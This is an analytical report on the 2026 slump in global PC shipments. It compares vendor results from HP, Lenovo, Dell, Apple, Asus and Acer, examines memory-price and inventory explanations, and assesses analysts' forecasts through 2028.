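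Best Buy is only one chain in one country, and its computing category covers more than PCs. The retail analyst Thomas Paulson says half of Best Buy's customers earn $100,000 or more. The cheapest laptops were disappearing, so buyers with less money probably cut back further, and worldwide purchases may have fallen by more than Best Buy's sales did.

Part of the 25% rise comes from a shift to better machines. Bonfig described "really, really strong demand above $1,500". High prices may not explain the whole fall in units, as some people had already replaced their PCs because of Windows 10.

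**More expensive models.** HP's results support Banerjee here. Its PC division's revenue rose 14% while it shipped 29% fewer machines, so revenue per PC rose by about 60%. Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026) reports that revenue rose 23% from business customers and fell 7% from consumers. Shipments to the two groups fell 28% and 31% respectively, so revenue rose by about 70% per business PC and 35% per consumer PC. Parts costs alone would hardly justify a 70% increase. HP must have sold a much larger share of expensive machines, though some of the revenue may come from accessories and services. AI PCs made up nearly 60% of its shipments, against a target of 50%.

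Dell's PC revenue grew by only 3% in the quarter to October 30, after growing 20% in the previous quarter, according to The Business Times' *Dell lifts annual forecasts after record quarter on surging AI server demand*. Some companies spent their computer budgets on servers and storage instead of PCs, a cause of the fall that neither Gartner nor IDC stresses.

HP reported tougher price competition in the autumn and Dell discounted its XPS 13, but American consumer prices for computers were still rising in October. This is consistent with Ubrani's forecast of promotions and short-term relief without a return to the previous year's prices, but not with a large surplus of PCs.

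A retailer with high stock may also have reason not to clear it, because a laptop bought in June is worth keeping if its replacement will cost more in January. Bonfig said that Best Buy's advance purchases had put it in a good position for the holiday quarter. Windows Central gives another reason, which is that sellers paid high prices for their stock in the first half of the year and would not want to sell it at a loss.

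There is little sign of a large backlog of PC orders across the market. The record $132.3 billion of unfilled orders that Dell reported was for AI servers. Buyers faced long waits for some desktop Macs, but PC makers seem to have had enough processors overall.

The lack of a queue counts against the idea that vendors had buyers for millions more PCs than they could build. It counts less against Banerjee's claim that vendors had moved scarce components into expensive machines. A customer who wants a $400 laptop that is no longer available buys something else or keeps the old one instead of joining a queue. These lost sales look almost the same in the data as sales lost to high prices, and both result from the cost of memory.

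Stockpiling therefore better explains why shipments fell so suddenly between the second and third quarters, while high prices and the loss of cheap models better explain why purchases were so far below those of 2025. The phrase "rather than excess inventory" goes too far. But if prices had stayed at their 2025 level, vendors and shops would have had no reason to stockpile and would have found it easier to sell what they had.

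### How 2022 was different

In the third quarter of 2022, shipments fell by a similar percentage, 19.5% by Gartner's count. Demand was weak because many consumers had bought PCs in the previous two years, during the pandemic. The supply problems of those years had eased, so vendors could build plenty of machines despite the weak demand. In a Gartner release that Zawya (2022) carried, Kitagawa called high inventory "a major issue" and said that back-to-school sales had disappointed despite "massive promotions and price drops".

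The 2022 slump resembles the 2026 one in some ways. Both followed a wave of replacements, and in both the channel had more PCs than it wanted. Companies were also selective about what they bought. In 2022 Kitagawa blamed economic and geopolitical uncertainty and said that PCs were not at the top of companies' list, much as Dell's customers put servers first in 2026.

In 2022 parts were cheap and plentiful, so retailers had reason to discount unsold laptops quickly, because they might later have to compete with cheaper ones. In 2026 replacement machines were becoming more expensive, which gave sellers more reason to wait. Cheap parts also let vendors meet demand at low prices once the 2022 stock was gone. Selling the old stock in 2026 will remove one obstacle to new orders, but it won't make a $700 laptop with 16 GB of memory profitable again.

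Local events also reduced shipments in 2022. Shipments in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell 26.4%, the most of any region, partly because many vendors had closed their Russian operations that year. Lockdowns reduced demand in China. These events had little to do with stock, but they made the worldwide fall larger.

### The economy, tariffs and freight

IDC said in October that economic conditions had worsened since the previous quarter and might reduce demand further. It did not estimate how much this had already reduced shipments. A weaker economy makes people more sensitive to price rises, so the two effects are hard to separate.

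American spending gives little support to the idea that the economy was a main cause of the fall. Tronco (2026), in *Best Buy's new CEO inherits its fastest sales growth in five years*, reports that Best Buy's comparable sales, which cover existing stores and online sales, rose 6.1%, helped by gaming products ahead of two big releases. Modern Retail adds that the number of items sold across the chain was roughly flat, so customers were buying fewer computers while still buying other things. Conditions may have been worse elsewhere, and Best Buy's relatively rich customers would be among the last to cut back.

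Tariffs affected shipments mostly in 2025. Early that year, vendors feared US import tariffs and brought more stock into the country than they had planned. This stock met some of the American demand that would normally have come in the third quarter, so North American shipments in that quarter grew by only 1.6% from a year earlier, according to Gartner. That weaker base for comparison should have made the 2026 fall in North America look smaller.

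Some companies received tariff refunds in 2026. The refunds added $41 million to Best Buy's gross profit in its latest quarter and 15 cents a share to HP's earnings. They make it less likely that tariffs caused a new drop in shipments in the summer, though they don't show that tariffs had stopped affecting prices.

Disrupted freight is harder to rule out. Ngatia said in April that the conflict in the Middle East had raised energy and freight costs and was disrupting sea routes, especially between Asia and Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Sending PCs by air instead had also become more expensive. In October IDC again named logistical disruption as one reason there was no summer increase.

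Expensive freight raises the price of a PC, and a delayed ship can move a delivery from September to October. Such a delay reduces third-quarter shipments but not purchases for the year, and it should affect Europe more than the United States. HP's revenue is only a weak test of this, because it includes printers and rises with prices. It grew 10% in the United States, 8.3% in Asia Pacific and Japan and 9.3% overall, so it is unlikely to have collapsed in Europe. Omdia also counted larger falls at Lenovo, HP and Dell than the 17.6% fall among vendors outside the top five, although freight problems would normally hurt small companies more because they have less bargaining power.

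## Why HP, Lenovo and Dell lost more than Apple and Asus

HP's PC shipments fell by almost a third in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, while Asus's fell by less than a tenth. The table uses the IDC figures that IT-Online printed. The last column shows each vendor's share of the whole market's fall in units.

| Vendor | Q3 2025 (millions) | Q3 2026 (millions) | Change | Market share, Q3 2025 | Market share, Q3 2026 | Part of the total fall |
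|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 19.3 | 14.9 | −22.6% | 24.6% | 23.8% | 28% |
| HP | 15.0 | 10.3 | −30.9% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 29% |
| Dell | 10.1 | 7.6 | −25.0% | 12.9% | 12.1% | 16% |
| Apple | 6.7 | 5.9 | −11.3% | 8.5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| Asus | 6.0 | 5.5 | −8.6% | 7.6% | 8.7% | 3% |
| Others | 21.4 | 18.4 | −14.0% | 27.3% | 29.4% | 19% |
| Total | 78.5 | 62.7 | −20.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

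Lenovo, HP and Dell together shipped 11.6 million fewer PCs, about 73% of the total fall of 15.8 million, although they held just under 57% of the market a year earlier. Their combined shipments fell 26%, compared with 12% for all other makers combined.

Only Gartner's table lists Acer, the sixth-largest vendor, separately. ITPro reports that Acer's shipments fell 11.2%, and Hindustan Times reports that they fell to 3.86 million. Acer's market share rose from 6.1% to 7%. Lenovo, HP and Dell lost between 22% and 31% of their shipments in every count, while Apple, Asus and Acer did not lose more than 13% in any.

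### HP

HP's financial quarter ran from August to October, so it shares only August and September with the research firms' third quarter. In HP's quarter, its PC revenue rose 14% on 29% fewer machines. 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026) reports that the PC division's operating margin fell to 3.0%, from 5.8% a year earlier. On revenue of $11.8 billion, that is an operating profit of about $350 million, down from roughly $600 million. *HP's Q3 Earnings Beat on Revenue and EPS* (Estrada, 2026) puts the margin at 4.6% in the three months to July.

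HP had raised its prices and sold more expensive machines, but its finance chief, Karen Parkhill, said this "did not fully cover the rapidly rising costs" (NDTV Profit's *HP Gives Profit Forecast Aiming Tighter Grip On Memory Costs*). HP's revenue per PC rose about 60%, so the cost of making and selling the average PC must have risen about 65% for the margin to shrink as it did. Alspach reports that memory and storage went from 15–18% of HP's parts cost to nearly 40% within the financial year. If all other parts had cost the same, that would have raised the total parts cost by about 40%. Most of the rest of the increase probably came from better-equipped machines, and some from spreading overheads over fewer PCs.

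HP's fall in shipments in the autumn seems to have come more from weak demand than from a shortage of memory. In August, HP (2026) reported "meaningful improvements in memory supply and higher fulfillment rates", meaning that it could deliver a larger share of its orders. The decline in its shipments then steepened from 16% to 29%. Over the same period, its inventory grew and its distributors reported slower sales.

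### Lenovo

Lenovo's financial quarter matches the calendar quarter. Revenue at its devices division, which sells phones and tablets as well as PCs, rose 15% to $17.4 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Lenovo revenue hits record $30.2bn as AI business tops $10bn*. The division's operating margin stayed at 7.1%, so its operating profit was about $1.2 billion. That is more than three times the operating profit of HP's PC division, on about one and a half times the revenue.

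Lenovo's phone revenue also grew by a double-digit percentage, so its PC revenue probably grew by about 15%, like the division's. Since Lenovo shipped 22.6% fewer PCs, its revenue per PC would then have risen by nearly half.

Lenovo as a whole reported a net loss of $640 million, which *Lenovo-Aktie* (2026) attributes to special items, such as changes in the value of warrants (rights to buy Lenovo shares). Without those items, the company made a profit of $1.36 billion, so the loss was not a result of the PC slump.

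It is unclear why Lenovo could protect its margin and HP could not. One possible reason is that Lenovo also buys memory for phones and for a server business whose revenue had nearly tripled in a year, so memory makers have more to gain from keeping it as a customer. Dell also sells servers, and its PC margin held up fairly well too. HP sells PCs and printers, not servers. This is only a guess based on the pattern of results, and HP's heavier discounting in the autumn may matter just as much.

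### Dell

Dell Technologies reports that in the quarter ending October 30, revenue in its PC division grew 3% to $12.9 billion, while operating income fell 6% to $704 million. The division's operating margin therefore fell from about 6.0% to 5.5%. IDC estimates that Dell shipped 25% fewer PCs from July to September. The two periods differ by about a month, but combining the figures suggests that revenue per PC rose about 37%.

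Dell lost a quarter of its shipments even though business demand was stable, according to Counterpoint's figures in Digitec. Dell sells mainly to businesses, so demand was probably weaker than "stable" suggests. HP's shipments to businesses fell 28%, and Dell reported that customers were putting off new PCs in favour of servers.

PCs have also become a small part of Dell's business, bringing in less than a quarter of its revenue and about a tenth as much operating income as servers and storage. Servers and storage earned about 17 cents of operating income per dollar of revenue, compared with 5.5 cents for PCs, so Dell has little reason to compete for every $500 laptop order. Dell expects memory supplies to remain tight in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Dell double ses ventes trimestrielles et vise désormais les 200 milliards*, which gives it more reason to use them where they earn the most.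 But Dell buys server and PC memory as different products, so it can't simply move modules from one to the other.

### Apple and the MacBook Neo

Apple's Mac revenue rose 24% to $10.8 billion in the quarter that ended on September 26, above the $9.7 billion that analysts had expected, according to The Straits Times' *Apple sales meet estimates, though China is a weak spot* (2026). But IDC, Omdia and Counterpoint estimate that Mac shipments fell by about 11%, and Gartner estimates a 7% fall.

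The Mac revenue in Appleosophy's *Apple reports record September quarter as revenue hits $114.5 billion* (2026) is hard to reconcile with IDC's shipment figures. Dividing revenue by shipments gives about $1,300 per Mac in 2025 and $1,830 in 2026, a rise of 40%. But Apple's main new computer of the year was the $599 MacBook Neo. If one million of the 5.9 million Macs were Neos, sold at $700 each after price rises, the other 4.9 million would have brought in about $2,060 each, nearly 60% more than the average Mac a year earlier.

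Apple did raise prices by up to $200 on MacBooks and iPads at the end of June, according to Sims in *iPhone and Mac sales surge push Apple's quarterly revenue to $109 billion*. Mynavi News' *Apple 7〜9月期は12％増収、iPhone・Macがけん引 年末商戦期の見通しは予想下回る* (2026) adds that the expensive MacBook Pro sold well alongside the Neo. But $200 is only about 15% of $1,300. If revenue per Mac had risen by 15%, Apple would have shipped 7.2 million Macs, 7–8% more than a year earlier. Apple doesn't publish unit sales, and the research firms' estimates for this quarter may well be too low, so Apple may not have lost units at all.

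The Neo clearly helped Apple. According to Sims, it quickly outsold the MacBook Air and led Apple to double its production target. Mac revenue rose 29% in the three months to June, and Counterpoint says the Neo limited Apple's fall in the third quarter. The year-earlier figures included no Neos, so if total Mac shipments really fell 11%, shipments of other Macs must have fallen by more, partly because some buyers chose a Neo instead.

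A single large order can also change Apple's figures noticeably. Appleosophy reports that Apple sold around 170,000 Neos to students and teachers in the Philippines. If Apple shipped them all in the third quarter, its shipments would have fallen about 14% without them, by IDC's count. The order matters less for revenue, because at the launch price it would have brought in about $100 million, a twentieth of the increase.

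Apple was better prepared than most for expensive memory. Its new chief executive, John Ternus, said that carrying inventory had partly offset the higher cost, according to The Indian Express' *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite*. Apple also increased its purchase commitments by $33 billion during the quarter, although its chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, did not directly confirm a long-term memory deal. Excluding tariff refunds, Apple's gross margin still fell about one percentage point from the previous quarter, and Mynavi News reports that memory was the main cause. That margin covers the whole company, and Macs bring in less than a tenth of its revenue, so it is weak evidence of the profit on a Mac.

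### Asus and Acer

Asus, which reports by calendar quarter, increased its PC revenue by more than 25%, and co-chief executive S.Y. Hsu pointed out that the company had the smallest fall in shipments among IDC's top five (UDN's *華碩法說會／預告PC產業寒冬將至 明年全球市場出貨恐減10～15％* (2026)). Its revenue per PC must have risen by about 37%, the same as at Dell.

Asus held down its costs by buying memory strategically in the second half of 2025, according to Mynavi News' *ASUS、低価格ノートPCのメモリを16GBから8GBに削減か 価格高騰で* (2026). PC DRAM contract prices at least doubled in the first quarter of 2026, so the modules Asus had already bought cost half as much as new ones or less. Asus doesn't seem to have used these savings to keep its prices down. Infobae's *ASUS advierte que las computadoras básicas “podrían pasar a tener 8 GB* (2026) reports that it raised prices throughout 2026, and that Hsu blamed the slowdown on excessive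 price increases. By November, Hsu said that buyers of cheap and mid-range models would no longer accept the full increase, and that some of those models might go from 16 GB of memory to 8 GB.

Asus's earnings per share doubled, from NT$14.21 to NT$29.13, according to finanzen.at's *Asustek Computer stellte Quartalsergebnis zum abgelaufenen Jahresviertel vor* (2026). It was a record quarterly profit, but PCs and servers both contributed (UDN's *華碩示警PC市場逆風 未來幾季獲利恐承壓* (2026)), and server revenue had also doubled. The group's total doesn't show how much of the extra profit came from PCs.

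Acer also did well, from a lower starting point. Acer (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue rose 25% and operating income doubled to NT$3.0 billion, a margin of 3.3%. More than a third of its revenue comes from businesses other than PCs and displays, and those grew faster. Acer (2026) also reports that PC revenue grew 14.8% in September and 21.4% over the first nine months of the year.

Acer took many customers from its rivals in at least one country. Its sales of Windows PCs in Canada grew 14.2% in the third quarter while the industry average fell 21.3%, according to data from the research firm Circana in UDN's *宏碁加拿大個人電腦於第3季居冠 逆勢成長展現強勁動能* (2026). That made Acer the largest seller there, with 22.1% of the market.

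### Losing units and losing money

Every large vendor took in more money from fewer PCs, if the shipment estimates are right, but they did not all earn more profit.

| Vendor | Months | PC shipments | Revenue | Revenue per PC | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | July–September | −22.6% | +15%, with phones and tablets | about +50% | Operating margin steady at 7.1% |
| HP | August–October | −29% | +14% | about +60% | Operating profit down about 40% |
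| Dell | August–October | −25.0% | +3% | about +37% | Operating profit down 6% |
| Apple | July–September | −11.3% | +24% | about +40% | No separate figure for Macs |
| Asus | July–September | −8.6% | +25% | about +37% | Group earnings per share doubled |
| Acer | July–September | −11.2% | +25%, whole group | | Group operating profit doubled |

(Shipments are IDC's estimates for July to September, except HP's, which are its own, and Acer's, which are Gartner's.)

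HP shipped fewer PCs and lost money. Dell's shipments fell by a quarter, but its profit fell very little. Lenovo shipped over 4 million fewer PCs but probably earned more from devices than a year before. Asus and Acer gained overall, although much of the increase may have come from their other businesses.

### Higher prices or fewer cheap models?

According to cash.ch's *HP trotz robuster Zahlen mit enttäuschendem Ausblick*, HP, Lenovo, Dell, Apple and Asus all raised prices. If larger price rises had caused the larger losses, revenue per PC should have risen most where shipments fell most. This fits HP and Lenovo but not Dell, whose revenue per PC rose by about as much as Apple's and Asus's while its shipments fell more than twice as far.

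The same average can result from different choices, however, because it also rises when a vendor drops its cheapest laptops. Dell's revenue per PC was about $1,240 a year earlier. As a hypothetical example, if it had stopped shipping 2.5 million PCs that sold for $600 each, the average for the rest would have been about $1,450. A 17% price rise would then bring that to the $1,700 Dell took in per PC in 2026. Leaving the cheap end of the market could therefore account for all of Dell's lost units with only moderate price rises. Dell's steep fall in American Chromebook shipments in the spring is consistent with this explanation, as is Gartner's remark about vendors' "reprioritization of scarce components".

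When the biggest brands offer fewer cheap PCs, other companies can win the customers who want them. Acer's gains in Canada and the success of the MacBook Neo fit this pattern. It would also explain why Acer, which sells many inexpensive laptops, lost so little in a year when shipments of cheap PCs fell most.

The explanation that vendors gave up volume to protect their margins fits HP less well, because its margin fell too. HP may have tried this and failed, as competitors cut prices and costs rose faster than HP could raise its own prices.

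### Stock, customers and supply

IDC instead thinks Lenovo, HP and Dell were probably still affected by stock they had shipped earlier in the year. For this to explain the whole difference between their 26% fall and the 12% fall elsewhere, distributors and retailers would have had to sell about 6 million of these vendors' PCs from stock instead of ordering new ones. That is possible, but it is a lot of stock, equal to around 8% of what the three companies would have shipped in the first half if they had kept their mid-2025 market share.

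Asus's figures support IDC's explanation. Its shipments rose 19.4% from the second quarter to the third by Counterpoint's count, while the market fell 13.8%. Asus had therefore shipped relatively few PCs in the spring, and its retailers had less left over to sell. HP fits the explanation less well. It shipped 16% fewer PCs from May to July than a year earlier, so if it overfilled its distributors' warehouses, it must have done so mostly before May. Apple also fits less well, because its shipments were strong in the spring but did not fall steeply in the summer.

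Differences in customers explain little of the gap. Counterpoint found that consumers were cutting back more than companies (UDN's *全球PC市場第3季出貨量年減21% 華碩、蘋果市占率逆勢上揚* (2026)), which should have helped Dell, HP and Lenovo and hurt Asus and Acer. HP's shipments to businesses fell 28%, almost as much as its total shipments, which fell 29%. The end of the Windows 10 replacements may have hurt large suppliers to businesses more, since companies had bought so many PCs in 2025. But it can't be the main reason HP's shipments fell more than Asus's, because both sell Windows PCs and HP's consumer shipments fell even faster than its business shipments.

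There is even less evidence that the three largest vendors had worse access to parts. HP said its supply had improved. Apple's shipments fell much less even though, Sims reports, it had months of Mac mini shortages because people were buying them to run AI agents. Early purchases of memory probably helped Asus and Apple more by lowering their costs than by letting them build PCs that HP could not.

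New products matter most for Apple. Asus says that its RTX Spark PCs, developed with Nvidia, sold out at launch despite their high price, and that it has more than 30% of that category. Machines with 128 GB of memory can raise revenue considerably but are unlikely to add many units. HP also had a successful premium range, with AI PCs making up nearly 60% of its shipments, but it still lost more units than any other vendor.

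### The prediction that size would protect large vendors

In December 2025 IDC expected Dell, HP, Lenovo and Asus to get through the memory shortage because of their long-term agreements and scale, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Vs PCs*. It expected regional manufacturers to face rising prices and tighter supply. This reasoning was sound enough, since a company that orders memory for 60 million PCs a year has more bargaining power than one that orders it for 600,000.

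But by IDC's own count, shipments fell 26% for the three largest vendors and only 14% for the small vendors grouped as "others". That group includes Acer, but subtracting Gartner's figures for Acer still leaves a fall of about 15%.

Other firms' counts are less clear. Shipments from vendors outside the top five fell 16% according to Counterpoint and 17.6% according to Omdia. Gartner's figures imply that shipments from vendors outside the top six fell about 25%, nearly the same as the combined drop for Lenovo, HP and Dell. IDC counts millions of PCs from small brands that Gartner does not, so the finding that small vendors did better than the giants depends heavily on PCs that are hard to track. All the firms agree that Asus, a large vendor but well behind the top three, did better than both the market and the three leaders. Gartner's figures show the same for Acer.

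Lenovo, HP and Dell may have benefited from their size earlier in the year. If they could get memory in the spring when smaller brands could not, they could build and ship more PCs before prices rose, and would then have had more stock left to sell in the summer. In that case their size did protect their supply, and their third-quarter shipments fell further because they had shipped more PCs earlier. Full-year shipments will be a better test of this explanation than any single quarter.

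Scale doesn't explain profits well either. Lenovo, the largest vendor, kept its margin, while HP, the second largest, lost almost half of its margin. Acer, which ships little more than a third as many PCs as HP, doubled its operating profit.

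## Forecasts for PC shipments and prices through 2028

IDC, Omdia and Counterpoint all expect shipments to have fallen more steeply in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third. For 2027, their forecasts range from another fall of more than a tenth to almost no change.

| Firm | Published | Q4 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | December 2026 | about 58 million PCs (implied) | −11.2% | +4.0% |
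| Omdia | October 2026 | −24% | −7% | |
| Counterpoint | October 2026 | −27% | about level | |

IDC expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% to 255 million in 2026, and then to 227 million in 2027, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). The 2027 total would be the lowest since 2005, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). Growth of 4.0% in 2028 would raise shipments to only about 236 million.

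IDC's forecast of 255 million PCs for 2026 implies fourth-quarter shipments of about 58 million, since vendors shipped about 197 million from January to September. That is 24% below the 76.4 million that Ubrani and Bouchard first counted for the fourth quarter of 2025. The fall may be closer to 30%, because IDC has since raised its figures for 2025. Its forecast drop of 13.9% to 255 million implies a 2025 total of about 296 million, up from a first count of 284.7 million, and roughly half of the increase seems to belong to the fourth quarter.

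### Why the forecasts for 2027 differ

A rough calculation from IDC's totals puts PC shipments in 2027 9% below those in 2026 if vendors ship 58 million every quarter, and about 6% below if they ship at the average rate of the second half of 2026. Forecasts of declines of this size therefore don't require a further drop in demand, because stockpiling inflated shipments in the first half of 2026.

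Omdia's forecast of −7% implies that shipments will stay close to their level in the second half of 2026. IDC's −11.2% implies that they will stay slightly below the fourth-quarter level, which is normally high. Counterpoint's forecast would require shipments to recover to about 64 million a quarter by IDC's count, 10% above the implied level for late 2026.

Counterpoint Research has been more optimistic about both memory prices and business demand. In July, its *Memory Crunch Ends PC Recovery as Global Shipments Decline* (2026) described memory prices as having stabilised after the second quarter and business demand as resilient, thanks to Windows upgrades. In the same report, analyst David Naranjo expected consumer demand to stay limited until component costs fell. By October, according to Digitec, Naranjo was describing a lasting adjustment to higher prices and longer use of PCs, which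 fits a market that levels off rather than recovers.

Both assumptions look weaker now. TrendForce forecast that DRAM contract prices would keep rising in the third and fourth quarters, though more slowly, and HP shipped 28% fewer PCs to businesses from August to October. IDC published its forecast after those results and assumes that memory will stay in short supply throughout 2027. According to ITHome (2026), IDC also considered rising prices for other parts and a weaker economy.

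Omdia forecasts a smaller fall for 2027 than IDC does, even though its analyst Ben Yeh said that the decline "may be just the beginning of a new downward cycle". Industry expectations are closer to IDC's, with Intel and AMD expecting a fall of 10% or more and Asus warning of 10–15%. These companies see orders before analysts do, but they also have reason to keep investors' expectations low.

### Prices and revenue

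IDC expects the average selling price of PCs in the fourth quarter of 2026 to be 34.8% higher than a year earlier. It expects a rise of 27.8% for consumer PCs, which implies a larger than average rise for business PCs. It forecasts an average price of $1,331 in 2027, up 15.7% from 2026, and $1,300 in 2028. The 2027 figures imply an average of about $1,150 in 2026.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
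| Shipments (millions) | 255 | 227 | about 236 |
| Average selling price | about $1,150 | $1,331 | $1,300 |
| Revenue (billions) | about $293 | about $302 | about $307 |

In 2027, PC shipments would fall 11.2% and prices would rise 15.7%, so revenue would grow by about 3% (0.888 × 1.157 ≈ 1.027). In 2028, shipments would rise 4.0% and prices would fall 2.3%, so revenue would grow by less than 2%.

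Most of the 15.7% rise has probably happened already. If the average price in late 2025 was near that year's average of about $950, an increase of 34.8% would bring it to roughly $1,280 by the end of 2026. The 2027 average would be only 4% above that.

IDC's figure for 2028 offers buyers little relief. At $1,300, the average PC would still cost over a third more than in 2025.

### How the forecasters did in 2026

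IDC has revised its outlook several times in a year, nearly always for the worse.

| IDC's forecast from | Shipments in 2026 | Shipments in 2027 | When the memory shortage eases |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −2.4% | | |
| February and March 2026 | −11.3% | flat | Shortage lasts well into 2027 |
| June 2026 | −11.3% | | Not before the end of 2027 |
| July 2026 | | | Early 2028 |
| December 2026 | −13.9% | −11.2% | Second half of 2028 |

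Ubrani and Reith give the first two forecasts for 2026. The forecast of a flat 2027 comes from IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026), which reported that the outlook was already worse than IDC's most pessimistic scenario from December 2025. The June forecast comes from IDC's *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026), which also predicted a 20% fall in shipments in the fourth quarter. The July date appears in ITPro's *The memory shortage is hitting PC sales hard* (2026).

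IDC has in effect cut its forecast for 2026 by about 8 million PCs since March. In March it forecast a fall of 11.3%, which comes to about 253 million PCs when measured from its first count of 284.7 million for 2025. Its December forecast was slightly higher, at 255 million, but rests on a higher count of the 2025 market. On that higher base, the March forecast would have been about 263 million.

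The change for 2027 is much larger. In February IDC expected 2027 to be level with 2026, as Counterpoint does now. Between June and December, IDC pushed back its expected date for relief by at least six months, so relief was no closer in December than in June.

Other firms' early forecasts were also too optimistic. In March, Counterpoint forecast a fall of 5% in 2026, to 262 million PCs, according to PC Gamer's *Global PC sales forecast to dip by 5% in 2026*. Counterpoint later reported falls of 4% in the second quarter and 21% in the third, and it expects a fall of 27% in the fourth, which would leave the year down about 12% or 13%. In March it also expected Dell, HP and Lenovo to suffer least and Acer and Asus to do worse, but the reverse happened in the third quarter. Gartner's early forecast of a 10% fall was closer.

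In December 2025, TrendForce's *Revises Down 2026 Global Notebook Shipments to a 5.4% YoY Decline* (2025) forecast shipments of about 173 million notebooks in 2026. TrendForce warned of a 10.1% fall if memory price rises did not slow significantly by the second quarter and brands could not pass on the cost. DRAM prices then rose by 47% in that quarter.

The errors were all in the same direction because every PC forecast depended on memory prices, which rose much faster than anyone had forecast. The current forecasts are not necessarily too optimistic as well, since a firm that has been surprised four times may now assume the worst. Judging by the past errors, though, the margin of error is wide. IDC's first forecast for 2026 was off by more than 11 percentage points, which is more than the gap between its forecast for 2027 and Counterpoint's.

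### The case for a shortage until late 2028

IDC argues that the shortage will be long because AI customers have secured supply into 2030 and 2031, most new factories will not ease it before 2028, and memory makers will serve AI buyers first even then.

Samsung plans to put 60–70% of its memory capacity under contracts that generally start at five years, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung, SK hynix expand binding memory supply deals amid prolonged shortage*. Each annual review can add another year, so the next review could extend a deal from 2030 to 2031, according to 박 (2026) in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*. SK hynix plans to sell more than half of its 2027 and 2028 output under such contracts.

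The memory shortage could end before the five-year contracts do. The contracts determine who gets part of the output, but they give little indication of how much memory will be available to everyone else. Most of them let prices move with the market, within limits. A cloud company could still be bound by its contract in 2029 while PC makers buy cheap memory elsewhere.

The contracts might also fail. Ben Barringer of the investment firm Quilter Cheviot told Reuters' *Micron joins rivals pitching AI deals as cure for memory's boom-bust cycle* that customers could renegotiate or abandon them if demand softened. Agreements made during the 2017 shortage were "even less binding than memorandums of understanding", according to an industry source in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Pricing, profit and cycles*. The current ones are backed by deposits, including $18 billion in cash that Micron alone had received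 by the end of July. Customers will not give up that much money over a small fall in prices, but they might in a crash, if the penalty cost less than the memory they no longer wanted.

The case is weakest on when new supply will arrive. TrendForce expects the supply of NAND flash to grow by up to 30% in 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts* (2026). It forecasts that NAND contract prices will fall by up to 5% in the first quarter, with prices falling in all product categories in the second. It expects conventional DRAM prices to rise by smaller and smaller amounts and possibly stabilize in the second half of the year. The bank BNP Paribas goes further and expects supply and demand for both kinds of memory to come close to balance by mid-2027. It moved this forecast a year earlier while IDC was moving its own date later.

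Cheaper NAND would help PC makers, but slowly. In Omdia's example of a standard PC, a 10% fall in the cost of storage would save about $15 out of $699 in parts. DRAM costs almost as much as storage, and its outlook is worse because memory makers still prioritize HBM and server memory. Overall memory supply could therefore come close to meeting demand while PC DRAM stays scarce, in which case BNP Paribas and IDC would both be partly right.

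IDC says memory makers put AI buyers first because they bring higher margins. By the spring, though, Micron's margins on PC and phone memory were at least as high, so the size of data-centre orders and the buyers' willingness to commit for years probably matter more. Similar margins also suggest a limit on how far PC memory prices can fall unless server memory prices fall too. If PC memory became much less profitable than server memory, makers would move more wafers to server memory, and PC supply would shrink again.

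### Acer's objection and China's new factories

In September 2026, Jason Chen, Acer's chairman and chief executive, disputed predictions of a long memory shortage. "It's impossible for the shortage to last until 2030," he said, in the translation quoted by TechRadar's *Is the RAM crisis overblown?* (2026). Lee's *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says* (2026) reports that he said memory was tight only at the high end of DDR5 and processors were no longer scarce. Tom's Hardware's *Acer CEO says memory makers are hyping 2030 shortage fears* (2026) reports that he expected PC prices to rise by another 5–20% towards the end of 2026, stay level in the first half of 2027 and then fall.

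Chen was answering companies such as SK hynix, which have talked of a shortage lasting until 2030. He thinks they repeat such warnings to keep their margins high. That is a fair reason to discount the warnings, but they could still be right. IDC, which does not sell memory, also expects a long shortage.

Judging by the summer shipment figures, he was right about processors. His remark about memory is also more plausible than it sounds. PC makers had cut production, so they could probably get most of the DDR5 they wanted at the current price, even if that price was several times higher than in 2025. Prices will fall only if memory makers compete for buyers, and Chen expects Chinese companies to make them do so.

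Chen and IDC largely agree about the first half of 2027. If the average PC already costs about $1,280 at the end of 2026, IDC's average of $1,331 for 2027 is close to the plateau that Chen describes. They disagree about the second half, when Chen expects prices to fall and IDC expects memory supply to remain tight.

China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, is growing quickly. Maruccia (2026), in *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers*, cites an estimate by Citrini Research that CXMT will make 350,000 to 375,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, about as many as Micron. (The headline's 40,000 is a monthly figure, but its 720,000 is quarterly. Monthly output had grown sixfold since 2020, to 240,000.) Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) puts CXMT's three existing factories at about 100,000 wafers a month each. New factories in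 Shanghai and Hefei, and a possible second one in Beijing, could take the total past 600,000. The Shanghai factory should reach volume production in 2027, while funding talks for the Beijing one are still under way.

YMTC, the main Chinese maker of NAND, can produce about 200,000 wafers a month. Its third factory should add 50,000 by 2027, and YMTC has set aside roughly half of that factory's output for DRAM, if the new DRAM chip passes its tests. Many of these capacity figures and dates come from unnamed sources.

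Doubling CXMT's capacity would add roughly a tenth to world DRAM supply, if its share of output is similar to its 9.5% share of worldwide DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. That is more than the 6.3% shortfall Gartner estimated for 2026, but only about half of what the industry adds in a normal year, and data centres could absorb it. The effect on PCs would be greater if CXMT sold the extra memory mainly outside the server market. Gartner estimates that servers take about 38% of DRAM, so an extra tenth of the total equals 16% of what everyone else uses.

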